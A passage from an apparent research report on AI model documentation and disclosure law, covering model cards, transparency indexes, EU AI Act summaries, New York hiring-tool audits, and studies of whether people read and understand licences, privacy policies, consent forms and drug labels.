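| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 2% |

Developers wrote most about the faults they could observe in their own tests, which account for about half of the incidents in the database. They wrote little about fraud and manipulation, which depend on what other people do with a model. However, the database reflects what journalists report, so its percentages don't measure how often each harm occurs. Journalists report on a deepfake of a politician, but they would almost certainly not hear about a counsellor who trusts a bad risk score for a year. Overreliance could be the main danger in a school and still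 rarely appear in either the documentation or the database.

A smaller study, *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025), compared cards with what experts think they should contain. The researchers drew 43 ethical requirements from 26 guidelines, three documentation frameworks, three earlier studies and ten actual cards. They chose five of the cards at random from 22 that the earlier studies had praised, and the other five from the 30 models trending on Hugging Face in January and February 2025. The five praised cards together covered 13 of the 43 requirements, and the five trending cards together covered 11.

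All ten cards included some information on the quality of data, training or test results. None covered what factors affect the model's accuracy, how a human could override its predictions, or how its developers had tested its output for bias. Article 13 will require vendors of high-risk systems to cover accuracy and human oversight, so a vendor that builds on one of these models would have to work out much of this itself. Ten cards are too few for a reliable estimate, but a larger study had a similar result. According to Mojica-Hanke and colleagues, Mamirov and colleagues scored 100 cards against the Act's requirements for technical files and found that technical details were usually present, while information on safety and interpretability was largely missing.

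### The Transparency Index

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 major AI developers on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36 as a group.

The average had been 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) replaced many questions and raised the standard for others, which accounts for some of the fall since 2024. Companies also cooperated less. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report on themselves fell from 74% to 30%, and companies that write their own reports tend to score higher. But some of the decline is real, since some companies no longer disclosed information they had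 published before.

No company adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data. A model trained on the test questions can score well by reproducing memorized answers, so without this disclosure a buyer cannot tell how much of a published score would carry over to new material.

The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses. Perhaps business customers ask for more information, which would fit the theory that informed buyers make sellers disclose. But three companies are a small sample, and a school district is usually not a direct customer of the company that built the model.

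Even a developer with a perfect score would tell the district little about its dropout tool. Of the 100 questions, 34 concern the resources that went into building the model, such as data, computing power and energy. Only a few of the others ask for information that the district or its vendor could use:

- how the developer numbers and retires versions of the model, and what changed in each
- how long it retains the data that customers send, which matters if the vendor sends pupils' records to the model
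- which uses it prohibits, since these might include some decisions about pupils
- what safeguards it recommends to companies that build on the model

A system card could hold most of this information, but neither it nor the index covers the predictor, which the vendor built itself.

### Whether a legal duty improves matters

Most of these cards were voluntary, so a law requiring their contents might close the gaps. Two sets of evidence from the AI Act and one from New York City bear on this.

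Since August 2025, Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using an official template. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for these summaries in January 2026. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller or more open publishers, and a Microsoft document that resembled the template but was not presented as the required summary. They checked each against up to 242 criteria and graded it for transparency, meaning clear and complete information, and for usefulness to people who want to enforce their rights.

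| Model | Publisher | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | B+ | A |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | B+ | C+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

The good grades show that a developer can complete the template properly without the staff of a large company, but not that the answers are true. Some developers also had an easier task, such as Bria AI, which trained only on licensed data, for which the template requires relatively little detail. In its document, Microsoft answered a question about public training data with "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

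The absence of the six leading companies is harder to interpret. Models already on the market when the duty began have until August 2027 to comply, and the European Commission could not fine anyone until August 2026. But many major developers had released updated models since the duty began, and Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were still working to understand the requirements. The search covers only the duty's first five months, when it carried no penalties and produced very little, so it cannot show what effect penalties have had since.

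Mojica-Hanke and colleagues collected their data just after fines became possible. They searched more than 4.2 million model, dataset and application cards on Hugging Face and found that 1,394 (0.033%) mentioned the AI Act in a relevant way. Of these, 1,129 included a statement about compliance or responsibility, typically a sentence or a short paragraph. Some stated that the model complied, and others that compliance was the responsibility of users in the EU. Few described the steps taken to comply. One developer claimed an exemption because its model fell below a computing-power threshold that appears in the Commission's non-binding guidelines but not in the Act.

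A developer can comply without naming the Act on a card, and free and open-source models are exempt from most of the documentation duties. The low count is therefore weak evidence of non-compliance and better evidence that the law had not yet changed what most people write on the site. The Act did change which models were available in at least one case, when the owners of the image generator Stable Diffusion withdrew two old versions partly to prepare for it.

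Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission an independent audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and race, and divides each group's rate by the highest rate. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.8. US regulators traditionally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

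For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for these documents at 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and have different duties, and each employer judges for itself whether its use is covered. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

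It also explains why applicants can't take an employer's silence as a sign of a bad result, as the unravelling theory predicts they would. The employer may have no tool to audit. An employer with a poor ratio also has good reason to withhold it. The city's penalties are $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, while publishing a ratio of 0.6 could lead to a much more expensive discrimination case. Nearly all the ratios that Wright and colleagues found were above 0.8, perhaps because employers with worse ones did not publish them. Colorado's draft rules could have the same weakness, because their narrower test also depends on how much weight the user gives the output.

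The published audits were not very informative either. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours locating and processing 116 of them, covering the period to early November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies. Most audits reported no ratio below 0.8, but many lacked demographic data for some applicants, and including those applicants could often have changed the result. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men, 45 of 100 women and 10 of 50 people whose sex nobody recorded. The published ratio for women is 0.9. If the 50 people in the last group were all women, it would be 0.73.

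Enforcement did little to correct this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city agency in charge and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that state auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the agency had found one. According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the agency had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit.

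A legal duty can produce documents that would not otherwise exist, but it produces few when companies decide for themselves whether the law applies to them and nobody checks. A duty to provide instructions for use should work somewhat better, because a school knows whether its vendor sent them and can ask for them before paying. But a school would still struggle to challenge a vendor's claim that its tool is not high-risk.

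### From the model's card to the tool in use

A card that meets every requirement on these lists could still mislead the district, because it describes only one version of one component under test conditions.

If the dropout tool counted the months before a student arrived in January as absences, the language model that explains the scores might write that she "has missed 70 days of school this year". That sentence is fluent and accurately reports the model's input. The language model's card might correctly describe its training, safety tests and tendency to invent facts without helping anyone find this error. Only the vendor's own documentation could describe the error, because it comes from the vendor's predictor and its connection to the school's attendance system.

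The vendor may not know enough about the language model either. Chae and colleagues point out that developers often train one model partly on another's output without disclosing this in any standard way, so companies that later use or build on the model cannot tell where its behaviour comes from. Most employers in New York lease their hiring tools, and Wright and colleagues note that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has access to the vendor's training data or the inner workings of its software. A school district would typically lack this access too.

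Updates can also make accurate documentation out of date. Suppose the vendor tests its product and prints the results in the instructions. Six months later, the developer retires that version of the language model, and the vendor switches to the next one, which writes more confidently and leaves out the word "may". Counsellors start to treat the explanations as facts, while the instructions still report the old version's test results. An audit that checked only whether the instructions included test results would still pass them.

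These audits show how poorly developers record changes, though they did not measure how often documents fall behind their products. The ten cards that Puhlfürß and colleagues examined recorded changes only through basic version numbers and dates. Gerchick and colleagues noticed that New York employers and auditors often replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. If a vendor did this with its instructions, a district that had not saved a copy could not later prove what it had been told when it signed the contract. Colorado's duty to notify deployers of material updates would help if the notice reached someone who still had the original document.

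Even current results for the right product may not predict how it performs in a school. For example, New York's law requires audits of tools that score applicants to report the share of each group that scored above the median. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women applied and 500 of each scored above the median, the audit would report a ratio of 1, meaning the two groups had equal rates. But an employer might interview only the top 5%. If those 100 applicants were 70 men and 30 women, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's would be 0.43.

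Overall accuracy can hide a problem in the dropout tool in the same way. Wrongly flagging 20 of the district's 30 newcomers would lower the tool's accuracy across all 2,000 pupils by only one percentage point, but the newcomers would stand out on the counsellors' Monday list. Tests on large districts where the flaw never appears would miss the problem. Someone would have to test the tool on the district's own data to find it.

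### Whether anyone uses the documents

Content audits cannot show whether anyone read, understood or acted on a document. Wright and colleagues went a little further than most, because their students searched for the New York documents as job applicants would. They concluded that the documents had limited benefit for ordinary applicants, partly because they were hard to find and use. This is evidence on the third condition, whether documents reach their readers, but the students were deliberately looking for them.

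Chae and colleagues compared the downloads of 500 models with the number of governance keywords in each model's documentation and found almost no relationship. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation. Chae and colleagues infer that user demand does not drive this kind of documentation. If people chose models partly for the risk information in their cards, one would expect at least a weak link. But the models were all popular to begin with, a keyword count is a crude measure of quality, and people may read a card carefully after choosing a model for other reasons. People can also download a model without reading its card, so only studies of readers can show how many people read the cards.

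## Whether people read consumer, privacy and medical disclosures

The most precise measurements of reading come from studies of software licences, privacy policies, medical consent forms and drug labels. Patients have more at stake than shoppers, who have little reason to read a licence. Doctors are most like school staff, because they use a product on other people as part of their job. But doctors are trained readers with a professional duty to know the risks, so they should do better than an IT coordinator working alone.

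### Software licences

In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) used the browsing records of 48,154 monthly visitors to 90 software companies' websites to measure how many shoppers opened the software licence. Only one or two in 1,000 retail shoppers opened it, and most of those read no more than a small part.

Bakos and colleagues' 2009 working paper gives detailed counts for a slightly smaller sample. In January 2007 a panel of US households let a research company record every page they visited and how long they stayed. Shoppers opened the licence in 55 of 120,545 visits to software retailers (0.05%). Among 3,534 shoppers who went as far as the checkout, six opened it at some point that month (0.17%). These figures overstate readership because they include anyone who kept the page open for a second. The median time on the page was 29 seconds, while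 the average licence had 2,277 words and would take eight to ten minutes to read.

That sample left out companies that made buyers accept the licence at the checkout. Marotta-Wurgler's *Will Increased Disclosure Help?* compared sites with and without this requirement, using data on 47,399 households and 81 retailers. Making buyers click "I agree" beside the text raised the share who viewed the licence by only about 0.36 percentage points. Reading the licence may not have affected purchases much either. Marotta-Wurgler's *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* found that people who opened a licence were equally likely to buy the product however one-sided the terms were.

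These numbers count against the theory that a few careful buyers protect everyone else. Bakos and colleagues estimated how many careful buyers a software seller would need before good terms became profitable to offer. Their example of a good term was a year of maintenance and support, which they put at about 20% of the product's price. Suppose 1,000 people are ready to buy a $100 program that costs almost nothing to copy. If the company includes support, it keeps $80 from each sale, or $80,000 in total. If it leaves support out, it keeps $100 from everyone who still buys, so it earns less only if more than 200 people read the licence and decide not to buy. At the rates in the browsing data, one or two people would do that.

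The threshold could be much lower for a flaw in hosted software, because the vendor pays for a repair once rather than for each customer. Suppose the vendor of the dropout tool earns $30,000 a year from each of 200 districts and could fix the newcomer flaw for $60,000. Losing three districts for a year would cost it $90,000, more than the repair. Three districts that read carefully could then protect the other 197, if the flaw affected those three and they were willing to leave over it. But if districts read as rarely as software shoppers do, probably none of the 200 would read the documentation.

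Bakos and colleagues also checked whether shoppers learned about licences from 25 popular consumer and technology sites, and found only three who had looked at information about licences there. They do mention one case in which very few readers were enough to make a company back down. In February 2009 a consumer site noticed that Facebook had changed its terms to users' disadvantage, the national press took up the story, and Facebook gave way. Journalists would take less interest in a small vendor of school software, and would need to see its instructions first.

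### Privacy policies

McDonald and Cranor, in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, calculated in 2008 how long it would take to read the policy of every website a person visits. The median policy among 75 popular sites had 2,514 words, which takes about ten minutes at 250 words a minute. They estimated that an average American internet user visited 1,462 different sites a year, so one reading of each policy would take

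1,462 × 10 minutes ÷ 60 ≈ 244 hours a year

or 40 minutes a day, at a time when people spent about 72 minutes a day online. Their range was 181 to 304 hours. (The paper's conclusion gives 201 hours, which does not match its own calculation.) The number of sites is the least certain input, because McDonald and Cranor had only weekly and monthly counts and had to extrapolate to a year.

Skimming privacy policies would save less time than one might expect. When McDonald and Cranor asked people to find a company's street address in its policy, it typically took 6.3 minutes. At that rate, skimming the policies of all the sites a person visits would take 154 hours a year. McDonald and Cranor also asked several simple questions about six policies of 928 to 6,329 words. The median time to answer them ranged from 18 to 26 minutes across the policies, and people typically spent a third to a half of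 it on the first question. People seem to spend much of the time finding their way around an unfamiliar document, even a short one.

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, watched 543 people sign up for NameDrop, a social network that did not exist. A "quick join" option let them skip the privacy policy, and 74% took it. The rest spent an average of 73 seconds on the policy, which takes about half an hour to read. Everyone then saw the terms of service, which take 15 to 17 minutes to read, and spent an average of 51 seconds on them. The terms allowed NameDrop to share users' data with their employers and the US National Security Agency, and required users to give up their first-born child as payment. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch report that 98% missed these clauses and 93% accepted the terms.

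According to CIO's *Goodbye, firstborn children*, the participants were undergraduates from one communication class who believed that their university was working with NameDrop and wanted them to evaluate it before its launch. This gave them some reason to trust NameDrop, so the 98% figure may be too high for people who sign up on their own. But school staff are often in the students' position. A counsellor who logs in to a tool her district has bought may well assume that somebody there has checked it.

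### Consent forms

People who join a clinical trial have much stronger reasons to pay attention. *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) pooled 103 studies that tested what participants, or the parents of child participants, understood.

| What they had to understand or do | Share who succeeded |
|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 76% |
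| The purpose of the study | 70% |
| Its risks and side effects | 67% |
| Name at least one risk | 55% |
| What a placebo is for | 53% |
| Chance decided who got which treatment | 52% |

The shares had not risen in thirty years. Consent normally includes a conversation as well as a form, so people given only the form would probably have understood less. But some studies tested people months or years later, so forgetting may explain part of the shortfall. Participants had the most trouble understanding how the trial worked as an experiment. Interpreting an AI tool's error rates takes similar knowledge, because the reader has to know how the vendor tested the tool before she can tell what the figures mean for her school.

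*The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) reviewed 14 studies that tested participants' knowledge in writing. The share who understood randomisation ranged from 10% to 96% across studies. In one Argentine study of 105 patients, 84% recalled reading the whole form and 51% rated their own knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14% scored high when tested. If a district asked its counsellors to sign a statement that they had read and understood a tool's instructions, the signatures would be weak evidence that they had.

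### Doctors and drug labels

A drug's official label is probably the closest medical equivalent of instructions for use. The manufacturer writes it under a regulator's rules, and it lists approved uses, doses and known dangers. Sullivan, Squire and colleagues (2022), in *Physicians' use of and preferences for FDA-approved prescribing information*, call the US version the Food and Drug Administration's primary tool for communicating how to use a drug safely and effectively.

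*Physicians' Drug Information-Seeking Behavior at King Abdulaziz Medical City, Western Region* (Qadi, Aseeri and colleagues, 2026) surveyed doctors at a large hospital in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, in late 2025. Nearly all of the 148 respondents looked up doses, side effects and which patients should not take a drug, all of which are on the label. Yet only 14% chose the drug leaflet as a source, and 6% used DailyMed, a US government website that publishes the official labels. 87% used UpToDate, a subscription service in which medical editors summarise the evidence, and half turned to pharmacists. Only 22% of the hospital's doctors responded, and more than half of those were residents still in training, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere.

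Other surveys found that more doctors use labels. *Physician Awareness and Utilization of Food and Drug Administration (FDA)-Approved Labeling* (Stanek, Sanders and Frueh, 2013) reports that 39% of 10,303 US doctors named the label when asked where they learned about genetic tests that guide drug treatment. In Shanghai, 78% of doctors said they always or frequently checked the package insert when they had a question about a drug, according to *Physicians’ Knowledge, Altitudes, and Perceived Barriers of Inappropriate Prescribing for Older Patients*. *Assessment of Physician's Knowledge of Potential Drug-Drug Interactions* reports that 93% of Chinese doctors surveyed used inserts to check whether drugs interact.

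Differences in the questions may explain some of the gap. Doctors may also rely on the insert more when they lack a good summary, and only 19% of the Shanghai doctors regularly used English-language reference databases. All these figures are self-reported, and self-reports can be far too high. Bakos and colleagues cite a survey in which 60% of students claimed to read or skim contracts before agreeing to them.

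Science-Based Medicine describes a survey that asked 599 primary care doctors and 600 psychiatrists whether US regulators had approved particular drugs for particular uses, which is among the most basic facts on a drug label. The average doctor was right 55% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. For drugs they had prescribed in the past year, the average was 60%.

Doctors know which parts of a label matter. In *Primary Care Physicians' Use of FDA-Approved Prescription Drug Labels*, Sullivan, O'Donoghue and Aikin showed 500 doctors an interactive label for a fictitious drug. The doctors most often opened the sections on safe use, such as the warnings. But the researchers gave them the label, which seldom happens in a busy clinic.

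Prominent warnings can change what doctors do. *Changes in the Use of Montelukast for Asthma* (May 2026) reports that use of the drug fell after it received a boxed warning, the FDA's strongest kind. *US Food and Drug Administration black box warnings*, a March 2026 review, also reports that such warnings affect use, but cites evidence that prescribers often fail to follow them, probably because many patients have several illnesses and take several drugs.

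*Impact of safety warnings for fluoroquinolones on prescribing behaviour*, a German study of more than 200,000 first prescriptions for respiratory infections, is more worrying for a school. Manufacturers' warning letters to doctors in 2008 and 2012 led to lasting falls in prescriptions of two antibiotics, though a letter in 2009 had no significant effect. Reducing overall use was easy because treatment guidelines already recommended alternatives. But doctors did not change how they prescribed to patients with heart-rhythm disorders or existing allergies, for whom such drugs can be especially dangerous. The newcomer flaw calls for a selective response, in which counsellors discount the scores of recent arrivals and keep using the rest.

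Disclosures may work better when they come with a required step at the moment of decision. In March 2007 the FDA added a boxed warning to a group of anaemia drugs. According to *Influence of safety warnings on ESA prescribing among dialysis patients*, doctors treating cancer patients also had to discuss the risks with each patient and complete a signed form, and use of the drugs fell sharply. Doctors treating dialysis patients did not have to do this, and the study found no comparable drop. The requirement may not explain all of the difference, because dialysis clinics could bill separately for these drugs until 2011 and so had a financial reason to keep using them.

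### Five reasons for not reading

Long documents put readers off, partly because readers expect to gain little from them. In *Blind Consent?*, Bartlett and Plaut found that changing the length of click-through agreements increased comprehension and made people more likely to reject the terms, and that common beliefs about the agreements also affected whether people read them. In *Recommendations for mobile apps for mental health treatment*, psychiatrists complained that package inserts list every possible side effect to protect the manufacturer, and some discouraged patients from reading them. School staff could easily take the same view of a vendor's long list of limitations. Reading time is less of an obstacle for them. If a district had fifty AI products, each with 10,000 words of instructions, one person reading 250 words a minute could finish them all in about 33 hours. Working out what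 each warning meant for the district would take much longer.

The number of documents people are expected to read matters more. Ten minutes is a reasonable time to spend on one privacy policy, but 244 hours is far too long to spend on all of them. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch found that people who felt overloaded with information were less likely to read the terms of service. In Jeddah, 60% of doctors cited the large number of drugs they handled as a difficulty. Small districts face the same problem, because the person who receives the AI instructions probably also receives the security notices, privacy terms and contracts for every other product. A large district can divide these documents among several people.

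Unfamiliar terms are an equally serious obstacle for a school. Nearly a third of the Jeddah doctors had difficulty understanding research findings and statistics despite their training, and a school's IT coordinator or counsellor has usually had less training of this kind.

A school district that can't change its vendor or contract still has more choice than someone who must accept a social network's terms or stay out. The district controls how its staff use the scores, so the instructions for use can be worth reading.

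Buyers also often receive documents after they have made their decision. Marotta-Wurgler cites a sample of 515 software licences, 52% of which buyers could see only after paying. A school will also see the instructions too late unless it asks for them before it buys. Late instructions can still help with the counsellors' weekly decisions, but only if they are at hand. Medicine leaflets show how much this matters. *Acceptance of Electronic Labeling for Medicinal Product Information Among Malaysian Hospital Patients* reports that, of 312 patients who looked for written information about their medicines, 108 used the package insert and five read the consumer leaflet on the regulator's website. Patients most commonly read the insert only when the medicine was new. If school staff do the same, they may miss an update notice sent a year after the purchase.

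### A school is not a hurried shopper

The main objection to using this evidence is that it describes individual shoppers, while a district is an organisation that has legal duties towards pupils, employs people to carry them out, and may spend tens of thousands of dollars on one product. Even shoppers opened licences slightly more often for free software, which they may have distrusted, and for products from smaller companies. A coordinator whose superintendent has told her to review a tool will almost certainly open its instructions, so the shoppers' rate of one or two in 1,000 should not be applied to schools. It remains relevant where staff act alone, as when a teacher signs up for a free chatbot to help with marking.

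The objection is weaker against the consent studies, which measured understanding among people who had already agreed to take part and had usually had the trial explained to them. Assigning someone to read instructions does not give that person the statistical knowledge to understand them. Organisations can also divide the work in ways that individuals cannot, and evidence on safety sheets passed between businesses tests this more directly.

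The findings on doctors hold up best against this objection, because doctors already have the duties and training it relies on. Many doctors still prefer to read a summary or ask a colleague than to read the official drug label, and their knowledge of what it says is patchy. Hospitals can partly make up for this because pharmacists and the editors of reference works study the labels for them. A district of 2,000 pupils is unlikely to employ anyone who does this for AI products, so a coordinator with a question about the instructions may have to ask the vendor.

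## Experiments on whether clearer documents change understanding and decisions

If many doctors prefer a summary to the official drug label, the reason may be partly that the label is unclear. The same readers might make better use of a clearer document. Researchers test this by randomly assigning people different versions of a document and comparing what they do afterwards.

These experiments measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse. A reader understands a document if she can answer questions about its contents, detects a risk if she realises that the product has a problem in her own setting, and acts if she then chooses or behaves differently. Suppose the dropout tool's instructions state that it counts missing attendance records as absences. A counsellor who can explain that sentence has understood it. If she realises that this affects the new arrivals on her Monday list, she has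 detected the risk, and if she then discounts their scores, she has acted. Most experiments measure understanding, and few measure detection.

### Mortgage forms and drug tables

In one of the clearest successes, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, tested a redesigned mortgage form on 819 people who had recently taken out a mortgage (Lacko and Pappalardo, 2007, *Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures*). Each person used loan papers to answer questions about two hypothetical loans. Half saw the forms then in use, and half saw a three-page prototype with all the key costs on the first page. On average, participants answered 61% of the questions correctly with the old forms and 80% with the prototype.

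| What readers had to identify | Wrong with old forms | Wrong with prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Total up-front charges | 87% | 22% |
| Charges for optional credit insurance | 74% | 30% |
| A penalty for refinancing within two years | 68% | 44% |
| The amount of the loan | 51% | 13% |
| Which of two loans cost less | 37% | 24% |
| A large "balloon" payment | 30% | 30% |

Some of the improvement came from new content rather than clearer design. The old forms stated only that a borrower "may" face a refinancing penalty, while the prototype stated whether the loan carried one and how much it was. The prototype also highlighted any balloon payment, yet just as many people missed it as with the old forms, so making a warning more prominent evidently does not guarantee that readers will notice it.

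In the FTC's experiment, the prototype form raised scores on the more complicated loans by about 22 percentage points, both for customers of mainstream lenders and for customers of subprime lenders, which serve people with weaker credit. This is more encouraging than Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument that disclosure mainly helps people who are already well placed. Scores on the simple loans rose by 16 points, so if AI instructions followed the same pattern, redesigning them would help most with complicated products. But the experiment measured only whether people could find and interpret costs while looking at the form, and nobody took out a loan based on it.

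Two doctors, Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, designed a one-page "drug facts box", a table that shows what happened to patients who took a drug and to patients who did not. Wiencke's *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"* describes two national trials that they ran with Gilbert Welch. In one, 109 people saw advertisements for two heartburn drugs with a facts box for each, and 122 saw the same advertisements with the standard list of risks and side effects. Of the people with the boxes, 70% recognised that one drug worked far better than the other, compared with 8% of those with the standard list. In the other trial, 72% of people with a box correctly identified how much a drug reduced the risk of a heart attack, compared with 9% of people without one. Of those without a box, 65% overestimated the benefit by a factor of ten or more.

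These differences are very large, but the standard material gave no figures on how well the drugs worked. The trials are therefore better evidence for supplying those figures than for putting them in a table. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, a review Woloshin co-wrote, reports that people given the boxes also made more informed treatment choices.

In *Risk communication in tables versus text*, Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020) gave 2,305 UK adults the same facts as either a table or prose, about either antibiotics for children's ear infections or flu vaccination for older people. Readers then answered 12 questions, such as how many of 100 children who took antibiotics had a ruptured eardrum. The table improved comprehension by 0.39 standard deviations. If scores followed a bell curve, the average table reader would have done better than about 65% of prose readers. The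 table helped people at every level of education and skill with numbers, but after six weeks its advantage in recall had shrunk to 0.12 standard deviations.

People who saw the table were no more or less likely to recommend the treatment to a relative. This does not necessarily mean the table failed, because Brick and colleagues deliberately chose treatments with no clearly best option. Someone can understand the harms and benefits better and still reach the same conclusion. A fair test of whether understanding improves decisions needs a case in which one choice is clearly wrong.

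### Privacy notices that changed nothing

Simplification had much less effect in an experiment reported in Ben-Shahar and Chilton's *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (2016). Their online survey asked people about risky sexual behaviour, supposedly to help develop treatments for sexually transmitted diseases. Before the questions, respondents saw either one of six versions of the same privacy notice or, in the control group, a blank screen. The versions followed recommended practices, such as clear titles, concrete examples and readable type, to different degrees.

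Recommended practices for making privacy notices clearer had little or no effect on people's understanding of the notice, their expectations about their rights, or their willingness to share personal information. University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate* reports that the clearest version told people that the researchers would sell their data and give it to insurance companies. Respondents were still satisfied with the policy, as was a group that saw only a blank screen. Ben-Shahar, one of the researchers, had already argued in print that disclosure fails, so he and his colleague Chilton circulated a draft of the paper before collecting the data to head off suspicion that they had looked for a particular result.

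Inattention can be only part of the explanation, even though the notice stood between respondents and the survey they had come to fill in. The same article describes an experiment in which Matthew Kugler and Lior Strahilevitz asked 1,441 American users of email and social media to read extracts from privacy policies about Google's scanning of emails and Facebook's use of face recognition. Some saw older, vague wording and others saw newer, explicit wording. There was evidence that people read the extracts closely, but the wording made no measurable difference to what they thought they had agreed to. Whichever version they saw, many considered the practices highly intrusive and assumed that they had authorised them. Strahilevitz's explanation was that ordinary readers, unlike lawyers, combine the text with their existing beliefs about what companies may do.

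School staff may have similar beliefs about products made for schools. A coordinator who assumes that a vendor tests its predictor on districts like hers could read "validated in districts with over 20,000 pupils" and remain just as confident.

### Accurate disclosures that made decisions worse

Three years before its successful test of the mortgage form, the FTC tested a notice that backfired. The US housing department had proposed requiring mortgage brokers to disclose what lenders paid them for arranging loans at higher interest rates. In *The Effect of Mortgage Broker Compensation Disclosures on Consumers and Competition* (2004), Lacko and Pappalardo showed about 500 recent mortgage customers the costs of two hypothetical loans. Some also saw one of three versions of the notice, attached to only one of the loans because the rule would cover brokers but not lenders that dealt directly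 with borrowers.

When the loan with the notice about the broker's payment was the cheaper one, about 90% of people who had not seen the notice identified it correctly, compared with 63% to 72% of those who had, depending on the version. Between 85% and 94% of people without the notice would choose the cheaper loan, compared with 60% to 70% of those with it. When the two loans cost the same, at least 95% of people without the notice recognised this, but only about half of those with it did. Most people in the latter group who picked a loan chose the one without the notice. The notice was accurate, but many readers apparently mistook the broker's payment for an extra cost. The researchers used short forms so that people would see the notice, so the result applies to people who see such a disclosure, not to everyone who receives one.

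This result counts against the theory that buyers treat a seller's silence as bad news, because here they avoided the seller that disclosed more. Something similar could happen with AI. Suppose two dropout predictors misjudge newcomers, but only one vendor has tested for this and reported the error rate in its instructions. A district comparing the two could easily pick the tool without the warning, which would give the honest vendor a reason to test less. Requiring every vendor to run the same test and report the result in the same format would prevent this, but requiring vendors to disclose only the limitations they know of could encourage it.

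Disclosing a conflict of interest can also make advisers exaggerate more. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) attributed this partly to moral licensing and partly to advisers expecting listeners to discount their advice. Cain's doctoral dissertation describes the experiment, which paired 147 students as advisers and estimators. The adviser examined a jar of coins closely and suggested its value. The estimator read the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and wrote down a guess, earning more for accuracy. Some advisers were also paid for accuracy, while others earned more if the estimator guessed too high. In one version, a note in large bold type disclosed this incentive to the estimator.

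| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

The jars held $18.16 on average. Disclosure raised the advice by $4, but estimators guessed only about $2.50 further below the advice, which did not make up for the extra exaggeration. The average guess happened to be almost exactly right because people tended to undervalue the jars, but individual guesses were further off. With disclosure, estimators earned less and advisers earned more, though both differences fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. In later experiments, disclosure made advisers more biased in some settings and less biased in others.

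Another experiment in Cain's dissertation is more directly relevant to how counsellors use risk scores. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate figures such as the population of the United States, after showing them a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. They told some students that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high or too low. The suggestions strongly influenced the answers, and the warnings had no significant effect. Similarly, a risk score of 85 may influence a counsellor even if it appears beside a warning that newcomers' scores are inflated, so hiding newcomers' scores could work better than explaining them.

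### Conversation and medical consent

Research on medical consent has compared improving a form with explaining its contents in person. Flory and Emanuel reviewed trials in 2004 and concluded that spending more time talking one-to-one with participants seemed to be the most effective way to improve their understanding. In a 2013 review, Nishimura and colleagues found good results from both longer discussions and improved forms. In a conversation, the reader can ask what a sentence means for her, and the other person can notice if she has misunderstood. A school could get a similar benefit from an hour's call with the vendor's engineers, but they would have to know about a flaw and be willing to discuss it.

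In the workshop slides *Putting Disclosures to the Test*, Krishnamurti and Schaub (2016) report that a consent form designed around patients' needs greatly increased engagement but made no difference to the critical decision factors.

### Experiments with AI documentation

Early research on AI documentation mostly involved specialists. In 2021 Karen Boyd gave 23 machine-learning engineers a dataset with deliberate ethical problems and asked them to think aloud while they used it. Eleven of them had a datasheet, a document that describes where a dataset came from and what it contains. These engineers mentioned ethical problems earlier and more often than the others. This is evidence that datasheets help people notice problems, but it comes from a small group with the training to investigate the data themselves.

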